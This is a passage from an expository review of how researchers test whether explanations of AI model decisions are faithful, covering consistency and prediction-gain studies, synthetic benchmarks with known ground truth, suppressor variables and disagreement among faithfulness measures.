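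Requiring similar explanations for similar inputs raises the same problem. Jacovi and Goldberg identify a second working assumption behind this requirement, that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that inputs that look similar to people may not be similar to a language model, because removing a comma can change its answer. A faithful explanation should then change too.

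Agreement between an explanation and the decision it explains is more plausibly necessary for faithfulness. If an explanation says that the postcode made no difference to a decision, but a different postcode would have changed it, the explanation is false. But researchers cannot rerun the same decision. They have to ask the model again with a different postcode, and if the model's answers vary anyway, the new answer may differ for unrelated reasons. So a failed test shows that an explanation is unfaithful only if the researchers have ruled out this ordinary variation.

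The distinction matters because some researchers want to train models to be consistent. *Position* (2026) proposes, among other things, changing the factors that a chain of thought describes as decisive and rewarding the model when its new answer fits what the chain implied. That could make explanations more accurate, at least for the kinds of changes used in training. Rewarding only agreement between explanations would favour a model that always prints "income".

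### A study of medical questions

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, September 2026) seems to show that consistency is worse than uninformative. The researchers gave six language models 150 questions from US medical licensing exams, asked each question ten times, and recorded how often a model repeated the same answer. In a separate test, each model answered and named five clinical concepts behind its choice. The researchers then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again, counting a concept as a genuine cause if the answer changed.

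Only 23.3% of the cited concepts passed this test. Across all 900 combinations of model and question, answer consistency had a rank correlation of −0.466 with the share of concepts that passed. The correlation was negative for every model, ranging from −0.32 to −0.65. Bolla and colleagues suggest that a model that always gives the same answer may be relying on a stable shortcut and making up its reasons afterwards.

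At least part of this result has a simpler explanation. A model with unstable answers will often change its answer when nothing has been removed. Suppose it chooses A in 70% of runs and B in 30%. Two runs on the same question will then differ 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time, so on average 42% of the irrelevant concepts the model cites will look like genuine causes. A model that always chooses A will score zero on the same concepts. Chance alone can therefore produce a negative correlation between consistency and this measure.

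The published figures allow a rough check. If a model gives its most common answer a fraction *a* of the time, two runs match with probability at most *a*, so they differ with probability at least 1 − *a*. The last column of the table gives this minimum for each model, assuming that answers in the removal test varied as much as those in the ten repeated runs.

| Model | Answer consistency | Share of removals that changed the answer | Minimum expected from chance |
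|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| MedGemma | 0.96 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.91 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| OpenBioLLM | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.27 |

Chance could account for OpenBioLLM's entire score but not for DeepSeek-R1's, since a model with five options and an average consistency of 0.92 would give different answers between runs no more than about 15% of the time. So removing concepts did have some effect, but the size of that effect varies between models in a way the raw scores don't show.

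Whether the assumption behind the table holds depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Bolla and colleagues give a temperature of 0.7 for the ten repeated runs but do not state one for the removal test. At a temperature of zero, a model nearly always gives the same answer to the same question, so chance changes would largely disappear. The correlation might remain, however, because a model that is almost evenly split between two answers may switch after any small edit, including the removal of an irrelevant word. The study has no control for either problem. The researchers could have asked the unchanged question again, or removed words that the model had not cited, and subtracted how often the answer changed from the main result.

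The removal test can also miss real causes. If a lending model approves anyone with either a good income or a good postcode, and an applicant has both, removing either one leaves the decision unchanged. The test would therefore miss both reasons, even though the approval depends on them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* analyses a small system with the same structure, in which two internal parts copy the input and the output is 1 if either part is 1. Switching off just one part doesn't change the output. Its effect shows only if someone sets it to 1 while the input is 0, which changes the output to 1.

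Medical questions often contain several findings that point to the same diagnosis, especially when the diagnosis is easy. A model tends to answer such questions correctly and consistently, and removing one finding rarely changes its answer. This could explain why fewer cited concepts passed when the answer was right (21.2%) than when it was wrong (39.8%), which Bolla and colleagues call the "correctness paradox". It could also explain why only 3.5% of MiniMax's concepts passed on easy questions, compared with 38.2% on hard ones. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that removing a term can leave redundant clues in place, but they still interpret the low scores as a sign that the models invented their reasons after the fact.

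In the study's worked example, GPT-4o-mini cited "DiGeorge syndrome" and "hypoparathyroidism" for a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect, and the study counted both as genuine causes of the model's answers. Neither term appears in the printed case. If the full question doesn't contain them either, there was nothing to remove, and the answers changed for some other reason.

The study also found that pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts. Bolla and colleagues take this as a warning against trusting agreement between models. But the overlap between repeated runs of a single model was just as low, at 3 to 14%. The measure may count different wordings of a concept as different concepts.

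These points do not make consistency a valid measure of faithfulness, because the argument against it from outputs does not depend on a negative correlation. The study adds little to that argument.

### Explanations that help predict behaviour

The best evidence in favour of self-explanations is that they help observers predict what a model will do. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, from February 2026, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases on topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. In most of the datasets, the two cases in a pair were real records that differed in at most two features. Five other language models were given the first case and the tested model's answer to it, and predicted its answer to the second case, both with and without its explanation.

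The paper reports the improvement as a share of the greatest improvement possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, explanations raised accuracy from 72.5% to 82.05%, which is 9.55 of a possible 27.5 points, or a normalised gain of 34.7%. Normalised gains were positive for all 18 models and ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for a small Gemma 3 model.

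These results show that self-explanations carry some information about how the model behaves. They are also more informative than a consistency score, because the test compares what an explanation implies with what the model then does. Someone who defines faithfulness by behaviour can reasonably count these results as evidence of partial faithfulness.

They are weaker evidence about how the models reached their answers. The paper tried replacing each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. These borrowed explanations produced most of the same gain:

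| Explained models | Gain from their own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |

The other model had no access to the explained model's computation, yet its explanations gave 88 to 95% of the benefit. Most of the gain could therefore come from general knowledge of which reasons usually go with an answer. The original explanations may still be faithful, since two models may give the same answer for the same reason. The remaining advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 points is small, but it appeared in all five families and is the paper's best evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

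Part of the gain also comes from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect the answer to change too often. When the explained model gave the same answer to both cases, the predictor gpt-oss-20b wrongly expected a change 35.4% of the time without explanations and 18.2% of the time with them. The paper attributes this drop to useful information reaching the predictor, which may be right. But an explanation could have a similar effect by making the original answer sound well founded, without describing the answer's true basis.

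The gain depends on the predictor. From the paper's figures, the normalised gain was about 34% for Qwen3-32B and 23% for the stronger Gemini 3 Flash. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found a similar pattern with yes-or-no questions that require background knowledge. Explanations improved the predictions of both people and language models, by an average of about 31 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. The improvement also depended on how Hong and Roth altered the questions, and no single type of alteration gave the largest improvement throughout.

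Explanations can improve predictions of a model's behaviour on average and still fail seriously in some cases. In one moral dilemma in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, a car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, contrary to that principle. Across all the models, the normalised gain in prediction was 42.8% for diabetes cases but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas. For one Gemma 3 model, it was −30.4% on the dilemmas, so explanations made the predictions worse.

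Unstable answers explain some of the missing accuracy, since nobody can perfectly predict a model whose answers to the same question vary. The paper estimated how well a predictor would do if it always knew a model's most likely answer. For Qwen3-32B, that predictor would achieve a normalised gain of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% with the explanations. For a large Gemma 3 model, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%. Most of the shortfall therefore has other causes.

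Even an entirely false explanation can produce a large gain. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* uses real records to make its test cases realistic, but real records also preserve the links between features. Suppose an observer can predict 70% of the original lending model's decisions without an explanation. After reading the explanation "income", the observer predicts every decision from the applicant's income and is right in 950 of the 1,000 cases. The normalised gain is (0.95 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70), or 83%, although the model never uses income. The observer is wrong on all 50 applications where income and postcode differ.

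## What a synthetic test needs in order to separate the two

Only 50 of the bank's 1,000 records, those on which income and postcode differ, can expose the lending model's false explanation. Researchers who build a synthetic test make the data, the model or both, so they can produce as many of these revealing cases as they need. They can also know the right explanation before they ask for one, although this depends on what they treat as the right explanation.

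### Three things called ground truth

Researchers use the term "ground truth" for three different things:

- Human annotation records which parts of an input people consider good reasons for an answer, like the highlighted words in HateXplain.
- The generating rule is the rule that researchers used to produce the labels in the data.
- The model's rule is the rule that the trained model follows.

We can tell whether an explanation is faithful only by comparing it with the rule the model uses. Comparing it with human annotations tests only whether it is plausible. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) points out that an expert may reject a correct explanation because the model has found a pattern that nobody knew about.

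The generating rule involves no human opinion, so it looks safer. But using it assumes that a model that predicts accurately also follows the intended reasoning, according to an online catalogue of evaluation methods from DFKI, a German AI research centre.

The lending model shows how that assumption can fail. Suppose researchers generated the 1,000 records and labelled applicants as creditworthy exactly when their income was favourable, but training on these records produced the model that decides by postcode. The model would match 950 of the 1,000 labels, and 95% accuracy would look like good evidence that it had learned the income rule. Scoring explanations against the income rule would count "postcode" as wrong every time and "income" as right every time, which is the reverse of the truth. The DFKI catalogue also repeats a recommendation to score explanations only where the model's prediction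 is correct and confident. That filter would remove the 50 applications where postcode and income disagree, which are the ones that show which of the two the model uses.

With two yes-or-no facts there are only four kinds of applicant, so a rule's decisions on those four describe its behaviour completely:

| Income | Postcode | Income alone | Postcode alone | Both needed | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
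| Good | Good | Approve | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| Good | Bad | Approve | Reject | Reject | Approve |
| Bad | Good | Reject | Approve | Reject | Approve |
| Bad | Bad | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |

The 950 matching applications all fall in the top and bottom rows, where the four rules agree. The other 50 fall in the middle rows, where no two rules make the same pair of decisions. If the model rejects everyone in the second row and approves everyone in the third, its decisions fit only the postcode rule.

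Any other fact that goes along with postcode could also explain the model's decisions. Suppose the form also records the branch where each person applied, and branches in good areas serve only people from good postcodes. A model that reads the branch and ignores the postcode would make the same decisions on all 1,000 records. To tell the two apart, researchers can change only the postcode on an application, keeping the branch the same. If the decision stays the same for every applicant they try, the model isn't using the postcode.

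A test needs to make these swaps from more than one starting point. Under the "either is enough" rule, if an applicant has two good facts, making one of them bad doesn't change the decision, so the swaps miss both reasons. Both reasons show up when the applicant starts with two bad facts, because improving either one changes the decision.

### The Blame Problem

When an explanation disagrees with the generating rule, the explanation method may have failed, or the model may have learned a different rule that the method described correctly. Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, calls this uncertainty about where the fault lies the "blame problem". (A local explanation is an explanation of a single output.)

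One of the paper's examples comes from a benchmark whose data form clusters of points. For each cluster, the benchmark specifies which features count towards the label. In one cluster, the feature on the horizontal axis is specified as not counting, but a small neural network trained on the data uses it to separate that cluster from its neighbour. An attribution that credited this feature would be faithful to the network but would still receive a lower score.

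Akhavan Rahnama finds the same ambiguity in most other ways of evaluating explanations. Suppose LIME marks a bird's body as important in a photograph, but the model still recognises a bird after researchers blank out the body. LIME may have been wrong about the body, or the model may respond oddly to a picture unlike any in its training data. Similarly, when people fail to predict a model's answers from an explanation, the explanation may be poor, or the people may not understand the task.

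The paper's main recommendation is to test explanation methods on models simple enough to read. Logistic regression, one such model, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get the log-odds of an outcome, a way of expressing its probability. Suppose a lender's formula is 2 × income + 0.5 × postcode, with both features measured as distances from the average. For an applicant with an income of 0.1 and a postcode value of −3, income contributes 0.2 and postcode −1.5. Researchers can compare a feature attribution with those two numbers without guessing what the model learned.

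Even with logistic regression, test designers have to choose what to compare an explanation with. Some benchmarks use the model's weights, which in this example make income four times as important as postcode for every applicant. Akhavan Rahnama prefers the features' contributions to each prediction, which can differ between applicants and make postcode far more important for this one. Akhavan Rahnama also concedes that a method may explain logistic regression well but fail on the complex models that people need explained.

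### Networks with hand-set weights

*AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to neural networks by designing the network as well as the data. It first shows that designing the data is not enough. The researchers trained a network on two images, one for each class. One image had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the top left edge. The other had a round object in the centre and another near the lower right edge. The network classified both images correctly. When the researchers tested it on each object separately, it classified both edge objects correctly but only one of the two central ones, no better than guessing. They concluded that it had not used the centre at all.

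With only two training images, this is an extreme case. The split images were also new to the network, so the test shows that the edge objects were enough for a correct answer, but it doesn't fully show that the central objects had no influence when both were present. Still, the case clearly shows that a perfect score doesn't prove a model uses everything its designers intended. The statistician Leo Breiman used the term "Rashomon effect" for the general phenomenon that many models can be equally accurate while using different information.

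Zhang and colleagues therefore skip training and set the weights by hand. Their main network identifies the most common colour among several coloured patches on a plain background. It is built from an ordinary network operation called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. For whole numbers, the following formula gives 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise:

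above(x, i) = ReLU( ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1) )

Two such units can recognise one particular number N:

match(x, N) = ReLU( above(x, N − 1) − above(x, N) )

If N is 5, an input of 4 gives 0 − 0 = 0, an input of 5 gives 1 − 0 = 1, and an input of 6 gives 1 − 1 = 0. A pixel's colour consists of three whole numbers, for red, green and blue. The network checks each of them, adds the three results and subtracts 2, so only a pixel that matches on all three gives 1. Later layers count the matching pixels for each colour, and the largest count determines the output.

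Every pixel in the patches therefore affects the result by the same amount. Pixels of the winning colour support the answer and pixels of the other target colours count against it, so researchers can also check whether an attribution has the right sign. One version of the network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, about half as many parameters as a small standard image network.

If a method scores low on this network, the cause can't be that the network learned the wrong rule. A low score disproves any claim that the method works on all networks of this kind, but a high score doesn't prove it, because the method may fail on a different network. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their network does not fully resemble a trained one. To make it more similar, they added channels that respond unpredictably to colours the design doesn't cover, because trained networks often behave strangely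 on unfamiliar inputs.

### Transformers that run a known program

Swapping inputs shows which facts affect a decision but may not show how the model computes it. Explanations of a model's internal steps need a test in which those steps are known too. One way to build such a test is with Tracr, a tool that translates a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The resulting transformer runs that program by construction. But *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) explains that it looks very unlike a trained one. Most of its weights are zero, and each feature has its own place, whereas trained networks are thought to store many features in overlapping form. A method tuned to work on these networks might fail on ordinary ones.

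*InterpBench* is a collection of 86 small transformers trained to run known programs. Of these programs, 85 come from Tracr. The last is a simplified version of a procedure that other researchers had found in the language model GPT-2. The procedure works out who receives something in sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to".

The training method copies numbers from one run of the network into another. Suppose the program first looks up whether a postcode is good and then decides on the loan. Researchers assign the lookup to one part of the network. They run the network on an application with a bad postcode, but replace that part's numbers with the ones it produced for a good postcode. The program would approve the loan after the same substitution, so training rewards the network for approving it too.

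This procedure does not cover the parts of the network that have no assigned step, and those parts may contribute to the output. Gupta and colleagues describe a three-part network that computes 3x + 2 perfectly and whose assigned part passes every transplant test, although the other two parts also affect the output. They therefore added transplants into the unassigned parts and penalised the network if its answer changed. They trained their 16 main models until both kinds of transplant gave the required result every time on separate validation data. Without the added penalty, some unassigned parts still had a large effect on the output.

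The resulting networks' weights look much more like those of ordinarily trained networks than Tracr's do. In 11 randomly chosen tasks, their accuracy after parts were removed also tracked that of ordinary networks more closely than Tracr's did. However, each network performs only one task, and the check covers only inputs from that task. An unassigned part can also pass the check while adding a constant to the output, because transplanting the same value changes nothing.

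### When a model needs a feature that predicts nothing

Researchers may know the model's rule exactly and still disagree about which features are important. Suppose you weigh flour in a bowl and subtract the bowl's weight from the total. You can't work out how much flour there is from the bowl's weight alone, but you need it to get the right answer.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, study a model in the same position. The label z is either 1 or −1. The first feature contains the label plus some noise, η, and the second contains only the noise:

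x₁ = z + η

x₂ = η

The best model subtracts one from the other:

x₁ − x₂ = z + η − η = z

If x₁ is 0.5, the label could be 1 with noise of −0.5, or −1 with noise of 1.5, and x₂ shows which is correct. Suppose the noise is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A model that uses only x₁ is then right 84% of the time, and one that uses only x₂ is right 50% of the time, while a model that uses x₁ − x₂ is always right.

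Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a good model may use a patient's age to adjust the reading.

A suppressor can even get more weight than the informative feature. When the two features share only part of their noise, the best weights are in the ratio 1 to −c × s₁/s₂, where c is the correlation between the two noise terms and s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations. In one case that Wilming and colleagues plot, c = 0.8, s₁² = 0.8 and s₂² = 0.5. The ratio is then 1 to −1.01, so the suppressor gets slightly more weight even though it contains no information about the label.

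The table shows five of the measures they analyse, applied to the simple model for an input with x₁ = 0.5, x₂ = −0.5 and label 1.

| Measure | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in the model | 1 | −1 |
| SHAP, filling in a missing feature independently of the other | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SHAP, filling in a missing feature to fit the other | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Rise in average squared error when the feature is removed | 2 | 1 |
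| Pattern, the covariance of the feature with the output | 1 | 0 |

Only Pattern gives x₂ no importance. LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations all give it some, as do the deletion scores that many researchers use to measure faithfulness.

Haufe and colleagues regard this as a failure of the other methods. They think a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the label, because people will assume that it is. *Explainable AI needs formalization* gives examples of the harm that can follow. Someone looking for new causes of a disease might waste time on a suppressor. An auditor who sees that a hiring model gives weight to sex may conclude that it favours one sex, when it may be using that information to remove sex differences from another feature. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) adds that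 doctors might distrust a sound model if they see that it uses something they know to be unrelated to the disease.

They also argue that changing a suppressor in the real world may leave the output unchanged. With a heavier bowl, the scale reading and the bowl's weight go up by the same amount, so the calculated amount of flour stays the same. But if someone types in the wrong weight for the bowl, the calculated amount changes. So the question of whether the output depends on x₂ has two correct answers, one for changes in the world and one for changes to the model's input.

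The opposing view is that an explanation of a model should credit what the model uses. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) doesn't discuss suppressors, but its argument applies to them. It compares the two versions of SHAP in the table. The version that fills in missing features independently gives no credit to a feature that the model ignores. The other version can credit such a feature if it is correlated with one the model uses. For example, it credited body mass index in a mortality model that had no access to that feature.

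"True to the Model or True to the Data?" argues that a rejected loan applicant should get an explanation that is true to the model. The paper tests this on data from the lending site LendingClub by ranking each applicant's features with both kinds of explanation and replacing the top-ranked values with the average, one by one. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the ranking that was true to the model. For biologists looking for genes that affect the response to a drug, the paper recommends an explanation that is true to the data, because they use the model only to study the disease. In a simulation in which 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response, this kind of explanation found more of the 40.

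Researchers still disagree about which version of SHAP to use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites some who recommend the independent version for almost every purpose, and others who reject it for risk management because it tests the model on combinations of features that never occur together. Resolving this disagreement would not settle the dispute about suppressors, since both versions credit x₂.

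The case for crediting x₂ is stronger if the question is faithfulness, because the model computes x₁ − x₂ and an explanation that mentions only x₁ leaves out half of that computation. Haufe and colleagues don't really deny this, but they argue that faithfulness is not enough for the purposes people have in mind. They are right that a bare importance score is easy to misunderstand. An explanation such as "The model subtracts age-related variation from the blood pressure reading" would be faithful without suggesting that age predicts the disease. But a benchmark that defines importance by association with the label will penalize a faithful attribution whenever the model uses a suppressor, so its scores can't be treated as measures of faithfulness.

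### Requirements for the test

The data should contain only one rationale that is sufficient for the right answer. In the bank's records, income and postcode are each nearly sufficient. Researchers could instead generate 1,000 applications, labelled by income, in which income and postcode are unrelated and point to different decisions in about 500 cases. A postcode rule would then match only about half the labels, so a model that got them all right could not be relying on postcode alone.

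It is harder to design an image test that a network can pass in only one way. Zhang and colleagues point out that a network trained to tell squares from circles might use the whole square, its straight sides or just its corners. In Clark, Wilming and Haufe's *XAI-TRIS* (2023), some of the images contain either a T shape near the top left or an L shape near the bottom right. A missing T is as informative as an L, so a network could succeed by checking one location. Clark and colleagues count the pixels in both locations as important, but they accept that a model using only some of them is equally correct. They therefore chose scores that penalise an explanation more for highlighting irrelevant pixels than for missing relevant ones, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

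Because the data alone can't guarantee what a model learns, researchers also need to check that it uses the planted rule. They can do this by swapping one feature at a time, or with transplants like those in *InterpBench*, as long as the checks cover the kinds of input on which the explanations will be scored. High accuracy on data like the training set isn't enough. A network with hand-set weights needs less checking, but it is less like the models people use.

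A test that meets both conditions can still fail to separate faithful explanations from plausible ones. Suppose the researchers plant the income rule and confirm that the model follows it. An explanation method that ignores the model and always prints "income" would get a perfect score, and so would a language model that guessed the reason from general knowledge of banking.

To separate faithful explanations from plausible ones, a test needs a true answer that differs from the one people would guess. For example, researchers could use a rule that approves applicants whose postcode ends in an even digit, or train randomly chosen preferences into a language model. They could also train two models on the same kinds of application, one to decide by income and the other by postcode. An explanation method that always outputs "income" would then be right for only one of them. Comparing the two models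 also makes it easier to tell whether a method scores low because it can't describe a particular rule or because its explanations generally don't depend on the model.

### Choosing a definition of faithfulness

Even a fully known model may not have a single most faithful explanation. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this with a model that has four on-off features, here called A, B, C and D. Its score is 20 when all four are on. Switching off just one lowers the score by 12 for A, 3 for B, 2 for C and 1 for D. They compare three feature attributions on three published measures:

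- Infidelity is the average squared difference between the numbers in the attribution and the changes in the score when features change. In this example, the changes come from switching off one feature at a time.
- Sufficiency is the drop in the score when only the two highest-ranked features stay on.
- Comprehensiveness is the drop when those two features are switched off.

| Attribution to A, B, C, D | Two highest-ranked | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
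|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | A and B | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | B and C | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | C and D | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each attribution is the best on one measure. The first perfectly predicts the effect of changing any single feature but comes last on the other two measures, because the features interact. Switching off C or D alone makes little difference, since each largely makes up for the loss of the other, but switching off both lowers the score by 19.

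All nine numbers are exact, so better measurement would not resolve the conflict. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the general definition of faithfulness is incomplete. It requires an explanation to be accurate about the model, but a list of important features could mean either that the output would change without them or that they are enough to produce it. To complete the definition, a test has to specify which inputs it compares, which change in the output counts in the explanation's favour, and how it combines the results into one score.

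US lenders face this choice when they refuse credit, because the law requires them to tell the applicant the "principal reasons". Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed selecting these reasons with Shapley values, which divide the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference applicant among the factors. Shanklin and colleagues imagine someone with a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit. Together these raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has an effect without the other. Late payments add another 3, and recent credit enquiries 2.5.

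Shapley values split the joint effect of 4 equally, giving 2 to each of the two interacting factors. A notice with room for two reasons would therefore name late payments and enquiries instead. But correcting either of the interacting factors would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. The notice accurately reflects how the method divides responsibility, but not which single correction would help most. If the credit-use figure were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

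The choice of reference also matters. Shanklin and colleagues favour comparing the applicant with someone who only just qualified, since the notice is supposed to explain why the applicant fell short. Comparing the applicant with an exceptionally strong one could produce different reasons from the same model.

Designers of synthetic tests also have to choose what makes an input relevant. *AttributionLab* treats the coloured patches as relevant and the background as irrelevant because it compares each image with a plain background. Painting a background pixel in one of the target colours would also change the count, so a test based on that comparison would treat the background as relevant. The "either is enough" rule for loans requires a similar choice. When an applicant meets both conditions, the explanation "income" is wrong if a reason is something whose removal would change the decision,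 but right if a reason is something that is enough for approval.

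## What generated images, tables and texts show about explanation methods

Three benchmarks from 2023 tested explanation methods on generated images and tables or on models with known formulas. Only two measured what the trained model was using.

*XAI-TRIS* by Clark and colleagues includes images that contain either a T or an L, and a harder set in which every image contains both shapes, each either added to the noisy background or subtracted from it. The label in the harder set depends on whether the shapes were both added or both subtracted, so neither shape predicts it alone. The networks classified at least 99.9% of these images correctly, so they must have used at least part of each shape.

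The sixteen explanation methods that Clark and colleagues ran, including LIME and SHAP, often did not significantly outperform an edge detector or random numbers, neither of which uses the network. But Clark and colleagues did not check which pixels their networks used, so an explanation could get a lower score for correctly describing an unexpected rule. Some background pixels could also act as suppressor variables, which the benchmark counts as irrelevant.

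*FunnyBirds*, by Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, uses generated images of 50 bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. The researchers removed one part at a time, recorded how far the network's score for the species fell, and checked whether an explanation ranked the parts in the order of these drops. The training images included birds with missing parts, so such birds were familiar to the network. Because the reference ranking comes from the trained network, an explanation is not penalized if the network has learned an unexpected rule. However, removing one part at a time can miss the importance of two parts if the network can use either one in place of the other.

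Of the 24 combinations of network and method, one that used BagNet had the best average score, 0.90 out of 1. BagNet evaluates small patches of the image separately and adds up the results. Every method had trouble ranking the parts.

Hesse and colleagues also tested ProtoPNet, which explains a decision by pairing a patch of the image with a similar patch from a training image. Both patches touched the same kind of body part in only 510 of 1,000 pairs. This count measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, because a person would find it odd to match a beak with a wing, but the network may have done so.

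In the third benchmark, the right explanation is part of the model's formula, so no removals are needed. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, used models that add up separate terms, each depending on one or more features. They tested five methods on 2,000 randomly generated formulas, and all five got worse as the number of features and interactions grew. SHAP did best. On a model of Boston house prices, where an error of 0 is perfect, SHAP's error was 0.001 and LIME's was 0.709.

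SHAP does well partly because of how it is defined. If no term combines features, SHAP in theory gives each feature its term minus that term's average, and Carmichael and Scheirer add the average back before comparing. SHAPR, the version that fills in missing features with values that fit the others, had an error of 0.111 on the same model, but some of that error may arise because SHAPR measures something other than those terms. The test also ignores how a method divides an interaction between features. If income and postcode jointly contribute 4, any split that adds up to 4 passes, whether 3 and 1 or 9 and −5.

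### Where a language model found its answer

Language models can answer a question from a passage in the prompt or from what they learned in training. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) uses these two possible sources to create a ground truth for testing highlight explanations. *Computational Linguistics* accepted a revised version in March 2026, and the paper is also the third chapter of Sun's Copenhagen thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*.

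The researchers first ask a model a question without a passage, such as where the football club Newport County has its headquarters. If it answers "Newport", they repeat the question with a passage that places the club in Ankara. A model that now answers "Ankara" must have taken the word from the passage, while one that still answers "Newport" has relied on memory. The researchers discard any question for which the passage agrees with the model's memory, because the answer could have come from either.

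They create four situations:

- One passage contradicts the model's memory.
- One passage is about something else but contains a tempting wrong answer, such as the statement that a wrestling company is based in Santiago.
- Two passages contradict both the model's memory and each other, with one placing the club in Ankara and the other in Calgary.
- One passage contradicts the model's memory and the other is irrelevant.

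When there were two passages, the researchers also swapped their order. They built the tests from four existing datasets and used five open models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

They then tested four kinds of feature attribution:

- Feature ablation replaces one token at a time with a blank and records how much the model's score for its answer falls.
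- Integrated gradients gradually turns a blank input into the real one and adds up how strongly the score responds to each token along the way.
- Attention visualisation uses the network's attention heads, the components that pass information between positions in a text. It picks the most influential head in the last layer and shows which tokens that head gave the most weight.
- MechLight, the researchers' own method, searches every layer for the head that most favours the model's answer over the rival answer, and shows that head's weights.

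The main results cover three questions. For the first two, Sun and colleagues measure how much the five highest importance scores reduce an observer's uncertainty about the source of the answer. If two sources were equally common, a 20% reduction would be like going from 50% to about 76% certainty. For the third, they divide 1 by the answer word's position in the ranking and average the results, so positions 2 and 4 give (0.5 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.375.

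| Method | Passage or memory? | Which of two passages? | Which word? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MechLight | 16.5% | 24.9% | 0.345 |
| Feature ablation | 19.8% | 17.9% | 0.175 |
| Integrated gradients | about 9% | low | 0.310 |
| Attention visualisation | about 9% | low | 0.147 |

The first and last columns are for a single contradictory passage. The last column gives medians, except the attention visualisation figure, which is a mean.

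Sun and colleagues conclude that MechLight is the best method overall, but it has an advantage the others lack. Choosing a head requires the rival answer as well as the model's answer, and nobody supplies a rival answer in ordinary use. MechLight looks for a head that promotes the passage's answer if the model answered from the passage, or the remembered answer if it answered from memory. The two kinds of head may distribute their attention differently in general, so the choice of head could itself reveal the source that the observer is trying to guess.

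All four methods did worse on longer passages. With two long passages, feature ablation and integrated gradients tended to favour the later one, while the two attention-based methods favoured the earlier one. Swapping the passages did not change this. Sun and colleagues suggest that the models may themselves be sensitive to position, but this cannot fully explain the pattern, because the methods erred in opposite directions on the same models and prompts.

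The ground truth is more reliable for the passage than for the word. To find "Ankara", a model has to recognise that the passage and the question are about the same club, so its answer may also depend on the words "Newport County", but the word test counts only "Ankara" as correct. The researchers examined 50 failures from each dataset. In about half of those from ConflictQA, the explanation highlighted names or descriptions near the answer. In about half of those from ConflictQA and World Capital, it highlighted words in the question. Some of these explanations may have been faithful. Replacing the highlighted words and asking the question again would show whether the answer depended on them.

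Sun and colleagues also compared their results with conventional faithfulness scores, which are computed by deleting or keeping the highest-ranked words. They call it surprising that integrated gradients and attention visualisation do poorly on the first question despite scoring well on deletion. Later they cite the same deletion scores to support a link between faithfulness and usefulness, so it is unclear whether the two kinds of test agree.

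### How LIBERTy changes one fact about a person

Word-level explanations don't help much in finding out whether education or race influences a hiring model, because a personal statement may convey either in many ways. Concept-based explanations instead give a number for the effect of a whole idea, such as "education". To test them, researchers need to know how the model's output would have changed if the applicant's education had been different.

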